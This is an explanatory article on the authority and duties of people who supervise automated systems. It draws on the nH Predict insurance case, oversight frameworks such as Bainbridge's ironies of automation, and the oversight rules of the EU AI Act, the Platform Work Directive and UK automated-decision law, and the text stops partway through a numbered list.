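# The authority and duties of people who supervise automated systems

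## What a human supervisor of an automated system is

A human supervisor of an automated system is a person whose job is to watch the system and act when it goes wrong. Nuclear plants, airlines, driverless-taxi companies, banks, health insurers and government offices all have such supervisors, and laws on artificial intelligence usually call this work "human oversight". A supervisor may be able to override the system, which means replacing or rejecting one of its outputs, or to stop it altogether. Lawmakers and companies treat the role as a safeguard against machine error, but how well it works depends on what the supervisor knows and can do.

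In a 2023 series for the medical news outlet STAT, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Casey Ross and Bob Herman described the care of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman who entered a nursing home in 2019 with a shattered shoulder. An algorithm called nH Predict, which compares each patient with a large database of earlier patients, estimated that she would be ready to leave after 16.6 days. A medical director at NaviHealth, the company that managed nursing home care for her insurer, cited that number in concluding that she had recovered enough for coverage to end. Payment stopped on day 17, although medical notes from that month show that she could not dress herself, get to the bathroom or push a walker without help. More than a year later, a federal judge found the decision "at best, speculative" and concluded that the insurer owed her for more than three weeks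 of treatment.

To say no and have it count, that medical director would have needed the power to grant more days without someone else quietly reversing the decision. The director would also have needed the medical notes, enough time to read them, and enough understanding of the tool to know that a prediction based on similar patients can be badly wrong about a patient who is sicker than most of them. Finally, the director would have needed to be able to say no without damaging their career.

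There is some evidence that NaviHealth's staff lacked several of these things. Ross and Herman report that when employees complained in 2021 that a physician reviewer kept overturning their recommendations for further care, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". By 2023, the case managers who prepared the files had a target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. The company disputes this. A manager said reviewers are trained to read every document, and UnitedHealth, which bought NaviHealth in 2020, says medical directors base their decisions on Medicare's criteria, not on the tool's output.

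Patients' families have taken that dispute to court. Their contract claims survived because UnitedHealth's own plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), told the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made care recommendations, and on how its internal AI Review Board examined nH Predict. Nobody has yet ruled on who really decided: in August 2026, as *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows, the two sides were still arguing over whether the company could amend its pleadings. (One number from the case travels badly. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, points out that the "90%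 error rate" is the share of appealed denials that ended in reversal, and the complaint itself alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. It is not an error rate for all denials.)

### The task and the oversight of the task

Whether a reviewer who signs off a denial is a supervisor depends on the definition, and until recently there was no agreed one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law to define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to a sufficient degree. "Deliberate" means that someone has to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation. A nurse who happens to notice a mistake is useful but is not carrying out oversight in this sense. The work is often distributed over several people, sometimes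 in different organisations, and consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring means observing the system against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. Intervening ranges from correcting one output to halting a process or retraining the model.

They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. This standard is more demanding than it may sound. The easiest task is to take over when the system reaches its limits. It is harder to catch errors that the system does not flag, and harder still to do so while leaving its correct outputs alone, so that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. Rejecting correct outputs adds harm, even when the supervisor appears vigilant.

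Gaube and colleagues separate the task layer, where the work gets done, from the oversight layer, which monitors it. Their example is a tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans. The task layer includes the tool, the hospital's protocols, and the radiologists who read the tool's flags and make diagnoses. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who checks whether the tool's performance is drifting. These are roles, so one person can hold both at once, as a frontline radiologist does when overriding a false alarm and reporting the pattern.

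The oversight layer usually needs dividing further, and Gaube and colleagues argue for at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs and tries to halt or change them before they do harm.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases and changes the system, the staffing or the task so that future cases go better.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts, for example when a hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to order a model's retraining.

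In Walter's case, only the medical director could have overseen the system in real time. But the director could not have learned from one file whether nH Predict tended to cut off people with complicated injuries too early. Someone would have had to compare predictions, recoveries and appeal results across thousands of patients, and someone else would have had to check whether the practice followed Medicare's rules. When the work is divided, each person may assume that another is handling the problem. Gaube and colleagues encountered this risk when they wrote out the roles in a hiring process with two official overseers.

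### Four conditions for doing the job

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person whom the organisation has put in the right place is an effective supervisor if and only if that person meets four conditions.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much the person needs varies. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough to disregard the ranking and report the fault to the maker. What does not count is a pseudo-option, such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the organisation ignores by default. (An option that is merely unattractive, like halting a whole production line, is still a real one.)

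Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do. The supervisor's knowledge need not be perfect.

Self-control means the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Sleep deprivation removes it, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, though in that case the fault is in the job rather than the person.

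The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that the person wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to the other interests at stake. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must both guard against unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. If the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict.

Translated into things an employer can provide, the conditions come out roughly like this:

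| Condition | What the employer has to provide | What the claims reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Authority | A decision to extend care that stands |
| Epistemic access | Information and training | The patient's notes, and knowledge of where the tool fails |
| Self-control | Time, and work that a person can stay attentive to | A caseload that leaves room to read and think |
| Fitting intentions | Incentives | No penalty for departing from the predicted date |

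The match is loose, since Sterz and colleagues expect training to help with all four conditions and list time pressure as a threat mainly to the first two. A person with seconds to react may neither understand the warning nor reach the button. Time appears beside self-control here because exhaustion and overload also wear down attention. On incentives, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies work psychology to the same four conditions, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop a person with bad intentions from overseeing badly, though a motivating job makes good intentions more likely.

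The four conditions from Sterz and colleagues rest on a conceptual argument, not on measured performance. Words like "sufficient" and "fitting" leave open how much of each thing is enough, which Sterz and colleagues say is deliberate. The conditions describe the supervisor, while Gaube and colleagues look at the harm that oversight prevents. The two approaches seem compatible, because the conditions can be checked before anything has gone wrong, while the harm can only be counted afterwards.

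An employer can therefore use the conditions to design the role, then use the record of harm to check whether the design worked.

The table deliberately omits liability. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome, but they warn against treating this as a blueprint for the law. A court, a statute or a contract can make someone pay for an accident that they had no means of preventing; the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a person in that position a moral crumple zone. In an experiment that ended in a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. Making such people liable would not give them that choice. It might even make them worse supervisors, because someone who expects to have to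 justify every override in a report may decide not to override.

### Approving and monitoring

If the claims reviewer does nothing, no denial goes out, whereas a plant keeps running even if the operator watching its control panel does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) base a taxonomy on this difference in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* and use it to clarify two popular but muddled phrases. A human is "in the loop" if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution, and "on the loop" if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent or change them.

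An older and influential scale of automation levels treats the change from approving actions to monitoring them as just one more step. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if a human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. A supervisor who falls asleep only delays the action at level 5 but lets any error through at level 6.

One person can have different kinds of control over the same system. Baum and Laux describe a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes by itself in an emergency. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to approve or veto, so the only control left is to adjust in advance how readily the brakes trigger.

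Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor a system's operations consciously and to intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. Someone who clicks "approve" on every case without real judgment does not meet that definition, even if nothing happens without the click. In its defence, UnitedHealth says that medical directors make every adverse decision. If this is true, it shows that these decisions require their approval, but not whether anyone was overseeing the nH Predict algorithm.

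An approver who reads the file carefully and refuses bad recommendations seems to prevent just as much harm as a monitor would, so the distinction could be called a matter of labels. Baum and Laux allow that an approver can also be an overseer, but they worry about combining the roles, because a person whose job is to keep the process moving has less distance from it and more reason to accept what it produces. Where no second person is available, they suggest putting an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer, or designing the system to show approvers where their judgment differs from independent benchmarks.

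### Automation bias and the ironies of automation

Even a supervisor with authority, information and time may accept a wrong output. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output as a shortcut, even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. Sterz and colleagues note that this is especially likely when a system performs well, because supervisors can then rationally turn their attention elsewhere. They add that a long run without bad consequences can lead to what psychologists call learned carelessness. A related effect is anchoring, where a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant, for example, will tend to notice the facts that agree with it. One partial remedy is to have people form their own judgment before they see the machine's output.

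People sometimes defer to automated systems for reasons other than bias. The NaviHealth employees whom Ross and Herman interviewed often disagreed with the algorithm and said so, but they described managers who pushed back. Training in critical thinking would not fix this, because the problem is one of authority and incentives. People also override outputs that are correct.

The deeper difficulty is much older than current AI. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described it in chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to replace the operator with automation, but they leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the machine do the rest.

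When the machine fails, the operator has to take over. Automation has removed the easy parts of the work that gave operators practice, and physical skills decay without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because it develops through use and feedback. Operators also need a feel for what the plant is doing during that shift. Manual operators used to arrive in the control room a quarter to half an hour early to get it, but someone who takes over in a hurry doesn't have it. Something is probably already wrong when the operator takes over, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than average.

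Monitoring is no easier. Citing vigilance experiments, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called the task impossible when the computer was installed because it decides better than people do, since the person checking it has no obvious standard to check it against and can at most ask whether its decisions look acceptable.

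Not all of this applies to the claims reviewer, whose problem was more likely too many files than too few events. One NaviHealth case manager had 27 patients, and 40 in a busy week. But the loss of skill does apply. Gaube and colleagues describe the same dilemma for AI, where relying on a system can erode the expertise people need to oversee it. In 1983, Bainbridge already suspected that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

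Bainbridge's proposed remedy was for operators to take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or, where that is impossible, to spend time on a simulator. Operators get some of this practice from responding to frequent alarms, so the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most spending on training. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge thought training for such faults should teach general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses.

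## What the law requires of the person assigned

Designers were free to ignore Bainbridge's advice. Since 2024, lawmakers in the EU and Britain have turned some of what a supervisor needs into legal duties. The EU's AI Act covers AI systems that do sensitive work, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that manage drivers, couriers and other workers through an app. British data protection law covers significant decisions about individuals in any industry. American insurers are subject to other rules, so none of the three would have helped Frances Walter, but her case is still a useful test of them.

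### The AI Act: one duty for the maker, another for the user

Under the AI Act, the provider, which makes the AI system, must build it so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, which uses the system, must choose and equip those people. Both duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on auditing these duties, lists education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine among the fields concerned. A system can operate in one of the Act's listed fields without being high-risk, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) points out, so an auditor must first determine whether the system is high-risk.

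The provider's duty is in Article 14. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables its overseers to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
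- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

These are mostly features of the product, so an auditor can test them directly. With a tool like nH Predict, the auditor could open a case, replace the predicted discharge date, and check whether the new date appears in the patient's letter. The auditor could also show overseers some real outputs and ask them to explain what each number means and where it is likely to be wrong. Automation bias is harder to test. The provider only has to enable overseers to stay aware of it, and an on-screen warning might be enough, but a person who is aware of the bias can still accept a wrong number.

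The law requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Before selling the system, the provider also identifies which oversight measures to build in and which to leave to the deployer. This flexibility is reasonable because not every system needs a stop button, but it means that the company selling the system makes the first judgment about how much control its overseers need.

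The Act's preamble offers some guidance on that judgment. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* page, the measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that the system responds to its human operator and cannot override its own built-in limits. Otherwise, the system could keep running after the operator presses a stop button.

The Act is far more specific about one kind of system, remote biometric identification. If a camera system matches a face in a crowd to a name, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed it. Both need "the necessary competence, training and authority". An auditor can check this by looking for two names and two separate confirmations on each match. The rule has a large exception, however. EU or national law can lift it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it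 disproportionate, and a wrong match in any of those fields could deprive somebody of their liberty.

Under Article 26(2), set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". An auditor would first ask who these people are. If nobody can name them, the deployer has not met this duty. The auditor would then check the training records, a written statement of what each person may do, and the support the deployer offers.

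Other parts of Article 26 give the auditor something to compare those documents with. The deployer must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and keep its automatic logs, so far as it controls them, for at least six months. Depending on what the system records, the logs may show whether an overseer has ever changed anything. (Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules of their own sector. That concession does not extend to Article 26(2), so a bank still has to appoint competent people.)

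### What "authority" leaves open

Neither article defines "authority". The word could mean the power to change one output or the power to stop the whole system, and the overseer might be able to act alone or might need a manager's signature first. Neither article has a rule about what happens after the overseer makes a decision. If the medical director in Walter's case had granted ten more days and someone more senior had quietly taken them back, it is unclear whether the director would have had "authority" under Article 26.

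The best reading of the two articles together is probably that "authority" includes at least permission to use whatever controls the provider has built for oversight. It would be odd to oblige the provider to build an override and a stop button for the overseers if the deployer could then forbid them to use either, since a working button that nobody may press is little better than a pseudo-option.

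Article 26(3), however, preserves a deployer's freedom to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. A deployer could let a claims reviewer override single predictions, let only a vice-president switch off the tool, and argue that the overseers together have all the authority they need. That argument is reasonable, since oversight often involves several people, but it fails if the vice-president never sees the cases and the reviewer cannot reach the vice-president in time.

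The Act's own rule on stopping has a similar gap. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. This duty falls on the organisation. The overseer is the person most likely to notice the danger, but Article 26 does not give them the right to suspend the system on their own judgment, nor does it set a deadline for a manager to answer a warning. An auditor could ask the deployer who can switch the system off if the overseer sees something alarming at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, and how long it takes to reach that person.

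The EU AI Act identifies the overseer by qualities rather than position. A senior engineer could fill the role, and so could a temporary contractor, as long as the deployer can argue that the contractor has the competence, training, authority and support the job needs. The columnist McClune (2026) complains in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that nobody has specified who the overseer is, how a company should meet the duty or how anyone will enforce it. This is too strong, because the five abilities in Article 14 are fairly concrete and Article 26 obliges deployers to cooperate with market surveillance authorities.

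How much this vagueness matters will depend on how auditors test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a job description contains the word "authority", but to find out whether the person can use that authority, the auditor has to watch them try, or at least look for cases in which they tried.

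### Why the AI Act's duties have not started

No deployer has to comply with Article 26(2) yet. The oversight duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that, an amending law took effect: the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

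- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

According to the law firm Steptoe, the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. The provider's duty in Article 14 (Section 2) and the deployer's duty in Article 26 (Section 3) are therefore both delayed. According to the regulation's preamble, the reason is that the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late, which made the burden on companies heavier than lawmakers had expected. The main scheme no longer covers machinery, and the Commission will write AI rules for it under separate legislation.

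The same regulation weakened a more general training duty that already applies. Article 4 of the AI Act used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff, but it now requires them to take measures that support its development. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that this lowers a company's risk if an individual does not know enough. Lawmakers said the stricter duty did not suit every company and was especially burdensome for small ones.

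Lewis Silkin notes that the specific requirement in Article 26(2) remains for people who oversee high-risk systems, but until December 2027 they can rely only on the softened duty and not on the specific one. Before then, an auditor can use Articles 14 and 26 as a standard for good practice, and a deployer that falls short of them is unprepared but not in breach.

### The Platform Work Directive: protection for saying no

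The EU has written a stronger rule for people who oversee the software of delivery and taxi companies. Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), covers systems that monitor workers or that take or support decisions about their tasks, pay, safety or accounts. It protects self-employed workers as well as employees. According to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026), about 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Some of them can lose their income overnight when a company switches off their account.

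The platform must have enough staff to oversee these decisions effectively and evaluate their effects. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to do so, "including for overriding automated decisions". An overseer who can only send comments to the software team therefore plainly does not qualify, whereas the AI Act leaves that question open. But Article 10 does not make an override final, and it gives the platform the power to modify or discontinue a system that discriminates or infringes workers' rights. The platform must use that power where appropriate.

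Article 10 also protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions. Neither of the AI Act's oversight articles includes a similar protection. The difference matters because an employer can deter supervisors from using a power they formally hold. A supervisor entitled to reinstate a suspended driver may instead accept the software's decision after seeing a colleague lose shifts for reinstating drivers too often.

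An auditor could test the protection against retaliation by checking what happened to the ratings, bonuses, shifts and contracts of the people who overrode the system most often over the following year. Bad outcomes would not prove retaliation, because someone who overrides often may also be bad at the job, but the auditor could use them to decide whose files to read next. Good outcomes would also be ambiguous if hardly anyone ever overrode the system.

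Employers and courts will have to work out how far the protection from dismissal extends. It covers people whom the platform has charged with "oversight and evaluation", but the directive also gives other people roles in the same decisions. Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must name a contact person who can discuss the reasons for a decision with the worker. The contact person must also have competence, training and authority, but the sentence that creates the role does not repeat the protection from dismissal. The paragraph that requires a human to decide on terminations lists no qualifications for that person.

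The person who decides on terminations is, in Baum and Laux's terms, in the loop but need not be an overseer. Someone who clicks "confirm" on two hundred terminations a day might satisfy the letter of the paragraph. The platform would still owe each worker a written statement of reasons, which makes thoughtless confirmation riskier. A careful platform would avoid the problem by formally assigning oversight to the people who decide on terminations, so that they also get the training and protection.

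The directive also requires the platform to evaluate, at least every two years, how its automated decisions affect workers across many cases. The platform must involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation. An auditor can ask for the last evaluation, see who took part, and check what the platform changed as a result.

All this depends on national governments, because a directive generally binds companies only once it has become national law. The deadline for this was 2 December 2026. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reported that all but four of the 27 member states missed it, and that unions feared some countries would use the occasion to weaken existing labour law. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, draws on the same reporting and names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Simet and Bacciarelli,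 writing the day before the deadline, had counted all of these except Lithuania.

Haász reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already meet some of the directive's requirements, that Malta and Cyprus have laws on the employment status of platform workers, and that about ten more states had finished consultations or published plans. These findings concern the directive as a whole, and a state could have dealt with employment status without implementing Article 10. An auditor therefore needs to look up the national provision on overseers, even in the states listed here.

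On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). In the four states that met the deadline, a platform's overseers should now have a protected power to override automated decisions, a year before the AI Act gives overseers in other industries any authority.

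### British data protection law: when a reviewer counts

The AI Act requires a deployer to appoint an overseer. British data protection law may allow a company to do without one, but extra rules apply if no human has any real part in a significant decision. A company that wants to avoid those rules therefore has a reason to claim that its reviewer has a real part in the decision, and the law needs a test of whether this is true.

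Britain inherited its original rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), from the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes it as a general prohibition, with narrow exceptions, on wholly automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply to decisions from 5 February 2026. Companies may now fully automate many more decisions, provided the people affected have safeguards such as the right to contest the outcome. Inside Privacy reports that the British regulator, the ICO, calls this a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". White & Case reported in July 2026 that changes to the EU's own GDPR were still under negotiation.

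Under the new British articles, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The regulator, the ICO, explains the phrase in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making. The reviewer should assess the decision early enough to influence the outcome, and should have the discretion and authority to alter the decision. They should have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks, and should take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

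The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision about a person. Checking a sample isn't enough, because the decisions outside the sample have had no human involvement. This affects companies that rely on what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. An auditor who reads one file in fifty may learn a lot about where a tool goes wrong and get it fixed, but the other forty-nine decisions still legally count as solely automated.

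The ICO also expects the person to review the case before the decision takes effect. In one of its examples, a bank's system sets credit limits in real time, and a person looks at a case only if the customer complains. That person may be competent and free to change the limit, but the decision has already taken effect, so the ICO treats it as solely automated. In another, a clocking-in system flags an employee for lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO considers that involvement meaningful. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

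That last example seems a little generous. It leaves out how long the manager spent on the review and whether the manager looked for an innocent explanation, such as a broken clock. The description would fit a manager who glanced at the data as well as one who spent an hour on it. An auditor can use the criteria to distinguish the two only after finding out what the manager did, which is one reason the ICO advises keeping a record of how the human took part.

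If UnitedHealth's account of its reviewers is accurate, the medical director who ended Walter's coverage would probably pass the British test. If the director had the notes but did not read them, the decision would fail on the last criterion, whatever the director's formal authority. The law also requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision relied on profiling, because reviewers can find a complex profile hard to explain or challenge. A prediction that compares one patient with thousands of others would therefore deserve particular suspicion.

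Whether the reviewer counts matters to a British insurer because decisions that use health data are still tightly restricted. A company can fully automate such a decision only if the person explicitly consents, or if a contract or another law provides a basis and there is also a substantial public interest. Otherwise, the decision is lawful only if the reviewer has a real part in it. The 2025 Act made the reviewer's role less critical for decisions that use no such sensitive data. A company whose reviewer turns out not to count may still be acting lawfully if it has provided the safeguards required for fully automated decisions.

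Many companies may be in that position without knowing it. In a draft assessment of the guidance's likely effects, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations apply "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently. The law firm Edwin Coe believes many employers use AI hiring tools without recognising that they have duties under data protection law. The obvious example is a tool that removes candidates before any person has seen them. Even if the recruiter thinks carefully about everyone on the shortlist, nobody has considered the candidates the tool removed.

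The British test is not yet final. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) page presents the guidance of 31 March 2026 as a consultation draft that will later inform a statutory code of practice. On 13 November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The definition of a solely automated decision is already law, but the criteria for applying it could change.

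### What the laws leave out

The table compares the three laws on five things that a supervisor needs.

| What the supervisor needs | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | UK GDPR, with the ICO's draft criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Required but not defined; the system must allow overriding and stopping | Required, and includes overriding automated decisions | Discretion and authority to alter the decision |
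| Competence | Competence and training | Competence and training | Training and qualifications to understand the system |
| Information | Overseers must be able to understand the system and interpret its output | Not listed separately for overseers | The reviewer must take the relevant data into account |
| Time | Not mentioned, though "support" might include it | Enough staff for effective oversight, with no minimum time per case | No minimum, but a review of every decision before it takes effect |
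| Protection from reprisal | None | Protection from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment | None |

All three laws deal with authority and competence, but only the directive protects supervisors from reprisal, and it applies only to platform companies. Elsewhere, a supervisor who is punished for overriding the system has to rely on general employment law or the employer's good sense.

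None of the three sets a minimum time for a case, perhaps because no single figure would suit both a credit card application and a nursing home stay. An auditor can still object to the time allowed by showing that the workload makes some other duty impossible. Suppose a reviewer has one minute for each file, and each file contains thirty pages of medical notes. A British company could not plausibly claim that this reviewer takes the relevant data into account, and a platform with the same workload would struggle to show that it has enough staff for effective oversight. Under the AI Act, the auditor would have to argue that "necessary support" includes time, or that nobody can effectively oversee a system at that speed. Both arguments seem sound, but no deployer will have to answer them before December 2027.

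## Choosing what the supervisor is to do

An employer that follows the AI Act must assign oversight to competent people, but it can largely choose what they do. It has to define their job before setting their authority, training and hours, which all depend on it. For example, someone who reviews insurance claims one after another needs time for each claim more than a stop button, while someone watching an automated car needs to be able to intervene immediately.

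Most supervisors do one of four jobs, or a mixture of them:

- Deciding each case. The system makes a recommendation, and nothing happens until a person decides. The medical director who ended Frances Walter's coverage had this job.
- Monitoring and intervening. The system acts by itself while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong, like the operators in Bainbridge's chemical plants.
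- Answering requests for help. The system acts by itself until it meets a situation it can't handle, and then it sends a question to a person. Driverless taxis work this way.
- Answering for a whole operation. A person takes responsibility for a fleet or a department, including its staff, their training and the places where the system may run, but rarely deals with a single case.

### What each role can prevent

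A person who decides each case can stop a bad output before it harms anyone, as long as the file contains some sign of the error. But they must spend time on every case, including the many that the system got right. They also see only the cases that reach them, so a recruiter can't rescue a candidate whom the hiring tool has already removed. Because they work one case at a time, they will also find it hard to see patterns across many files.

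Monitoring suits failures that develop slowly enough to watch, such as a tank gradually overfilling. A monitor can also catch a failure that the system has not detected, which is a big advantage over waiting for the system to send a request. The weakness is that people have trouble sustaining attention. If they can watch an uneventful screen for only about half an hour, as Bainbridge wrote, a monitor will be worst at catching rare and sudden failures, which are often the ones the employer was most worried about.

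Having the supervisor answer requests from the system avoids the vigilance problem, because each request gets the person's attention. It also lets one person serve many machines, although it is hard to determine how many. The supervisor's answers can keep a system from getting stuck, or from guessing when its software detects uncertainty. They can't prevent mistakes that the software makes with high confidence, because it sends no request in those cases. The supervisor may also give a wrong answer, which adds a new way for the system to fail.

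Someone responsible for a whole operation can prevent failures from recurring by retraining staff, keeping the system away from places where it performs badly, or taking it out of service. They will almost never stop a particular accident as it is about to happen.

Many organisations will therefore need more than one supervisory role. For example, if a company relies on people who answer requests from the system, somebody else should regularly review cases in which the system sent no request, because those cases include all the mistakes the system makes with high confidence.

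### What the person can change

Two supervisors with the same job title can differ greatly in how much they affect the result. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) define this difference precisely using an idea from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computers can work out in principle.

The idea is the oracle machine, a program that can pause, write a question on a separate tape, receive an answer from an outside source (the "oracle"), and carry on. Chiodo and colleagues treat the supervisor as the oracle. Let T be the program and f the function that gives the supervisor's answer to each question. Together, the supervisor and the program compute a function written T<sup>f</sup>, and one can ask how much the result depends on f.

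Chiodo and colleagues call a program's query to a person "real" only if, after the answer, the program can continue in at least two ways that lead to different sets of possible outputs. A program that collects the person's opinion and discards it makes no real query. They also let the person write an emergency stop symbol, which halts the program with no output, but this power alone does not make a query real.

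Counting the real queries gives three setups:

- In trivial monitoring there are none. The person can let the program finish or halt it, but what it produces if it finishes is the same whoever is watching. (Mathematically, the program defines a total function that is independent of the person.)
- In endpoint action there is exactly one, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. This corresponds to what mathematicians call a many-one reduction.
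- In involved interaction there are several, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The program does some work, the person does some, and so on. This corresponds to a Turing reduction.

With a route planner, for example, a driver who is given one route to accept or reject is doing trivial monitoring, and a driver who picks from several is doing endpoint action. In involved interaction, the driver helps settle the destination, departure time, number of stops and kind of road during planning.

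Two ways of offering a choice can be mathematically equivalent but very different for the person choosing. A fixed series of twenty yes-or-no questions is equivalent, in principle, to one choice from a list of 2<sup>20</sup> routes. But a driver can answer the questions in a couple of minutes, and nobody can read a list of about a million routes.

The scheme mostly gives sensible results for the four jobs. A claims reviewer who can write in a new discharge date is doing endpoint action. If the reviewer can only sign or refuse to sign, the classification depends on whether a refusal changes the outcome. It does if payment continues, but not if the file goes to a colleague who will sign it. A monitor who can only press stop is doing trivial monitoring. The name is misleading, because Chiodo and colleagues agree that this can be a crucial safety role. Answering requests for help is involved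 interaction, provided that the answers affect what the system does. The person who answers for a whole operation doesn't fit any category, because the scheme takes the program as given and this person can have it changed.

The setups also tend to fail differently. In trivial monitoring, Chiodo and colleagues expect fatigue, automation bias and people who lack the courage to halt the process. Endpoint action depends entirely on one judgment, so a confusing screen or a short deadline can spoil it. In involved interaction, people get tired, roles become unclear, and a long exchange may look like control even if the person's answers barely alter the output.

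A supervisor's role can also weaken in practice. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a legal case about the automated credit scores of SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Formally, a human made the final decision after seeing the score, but on their reading, the courts treated the arrangement as if the human were only monitoring.

Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction because it gives the person the most influence and because each real query reveals something about what the program is doing, which splits one big black box into several smaller ones. They want lawmakers to require at least some of it before oversight counts as "meaningful" or "effective". They acknowledge that after many exchanges it is hard to tell whether the person or the machine caused a harm.

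This preference seems right for decisions that can wait, and it would probably have helped Walter, but it goes too far as a general rule. Chiodo and colleagues themselves point out that people, unlike an oracle, take time to answer and get tired. If there is only a second to act, having a person who must answer several questions first is worse than having no person.

### Matching the role to the failure

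An employer can take time into account by working through three steps before writing the job description.

1. List the failures that somebody should catch. "The tool predicts too short a stay for patients with complicated injuries" is specific enough to be useful, while "the tool makes errors" is not.
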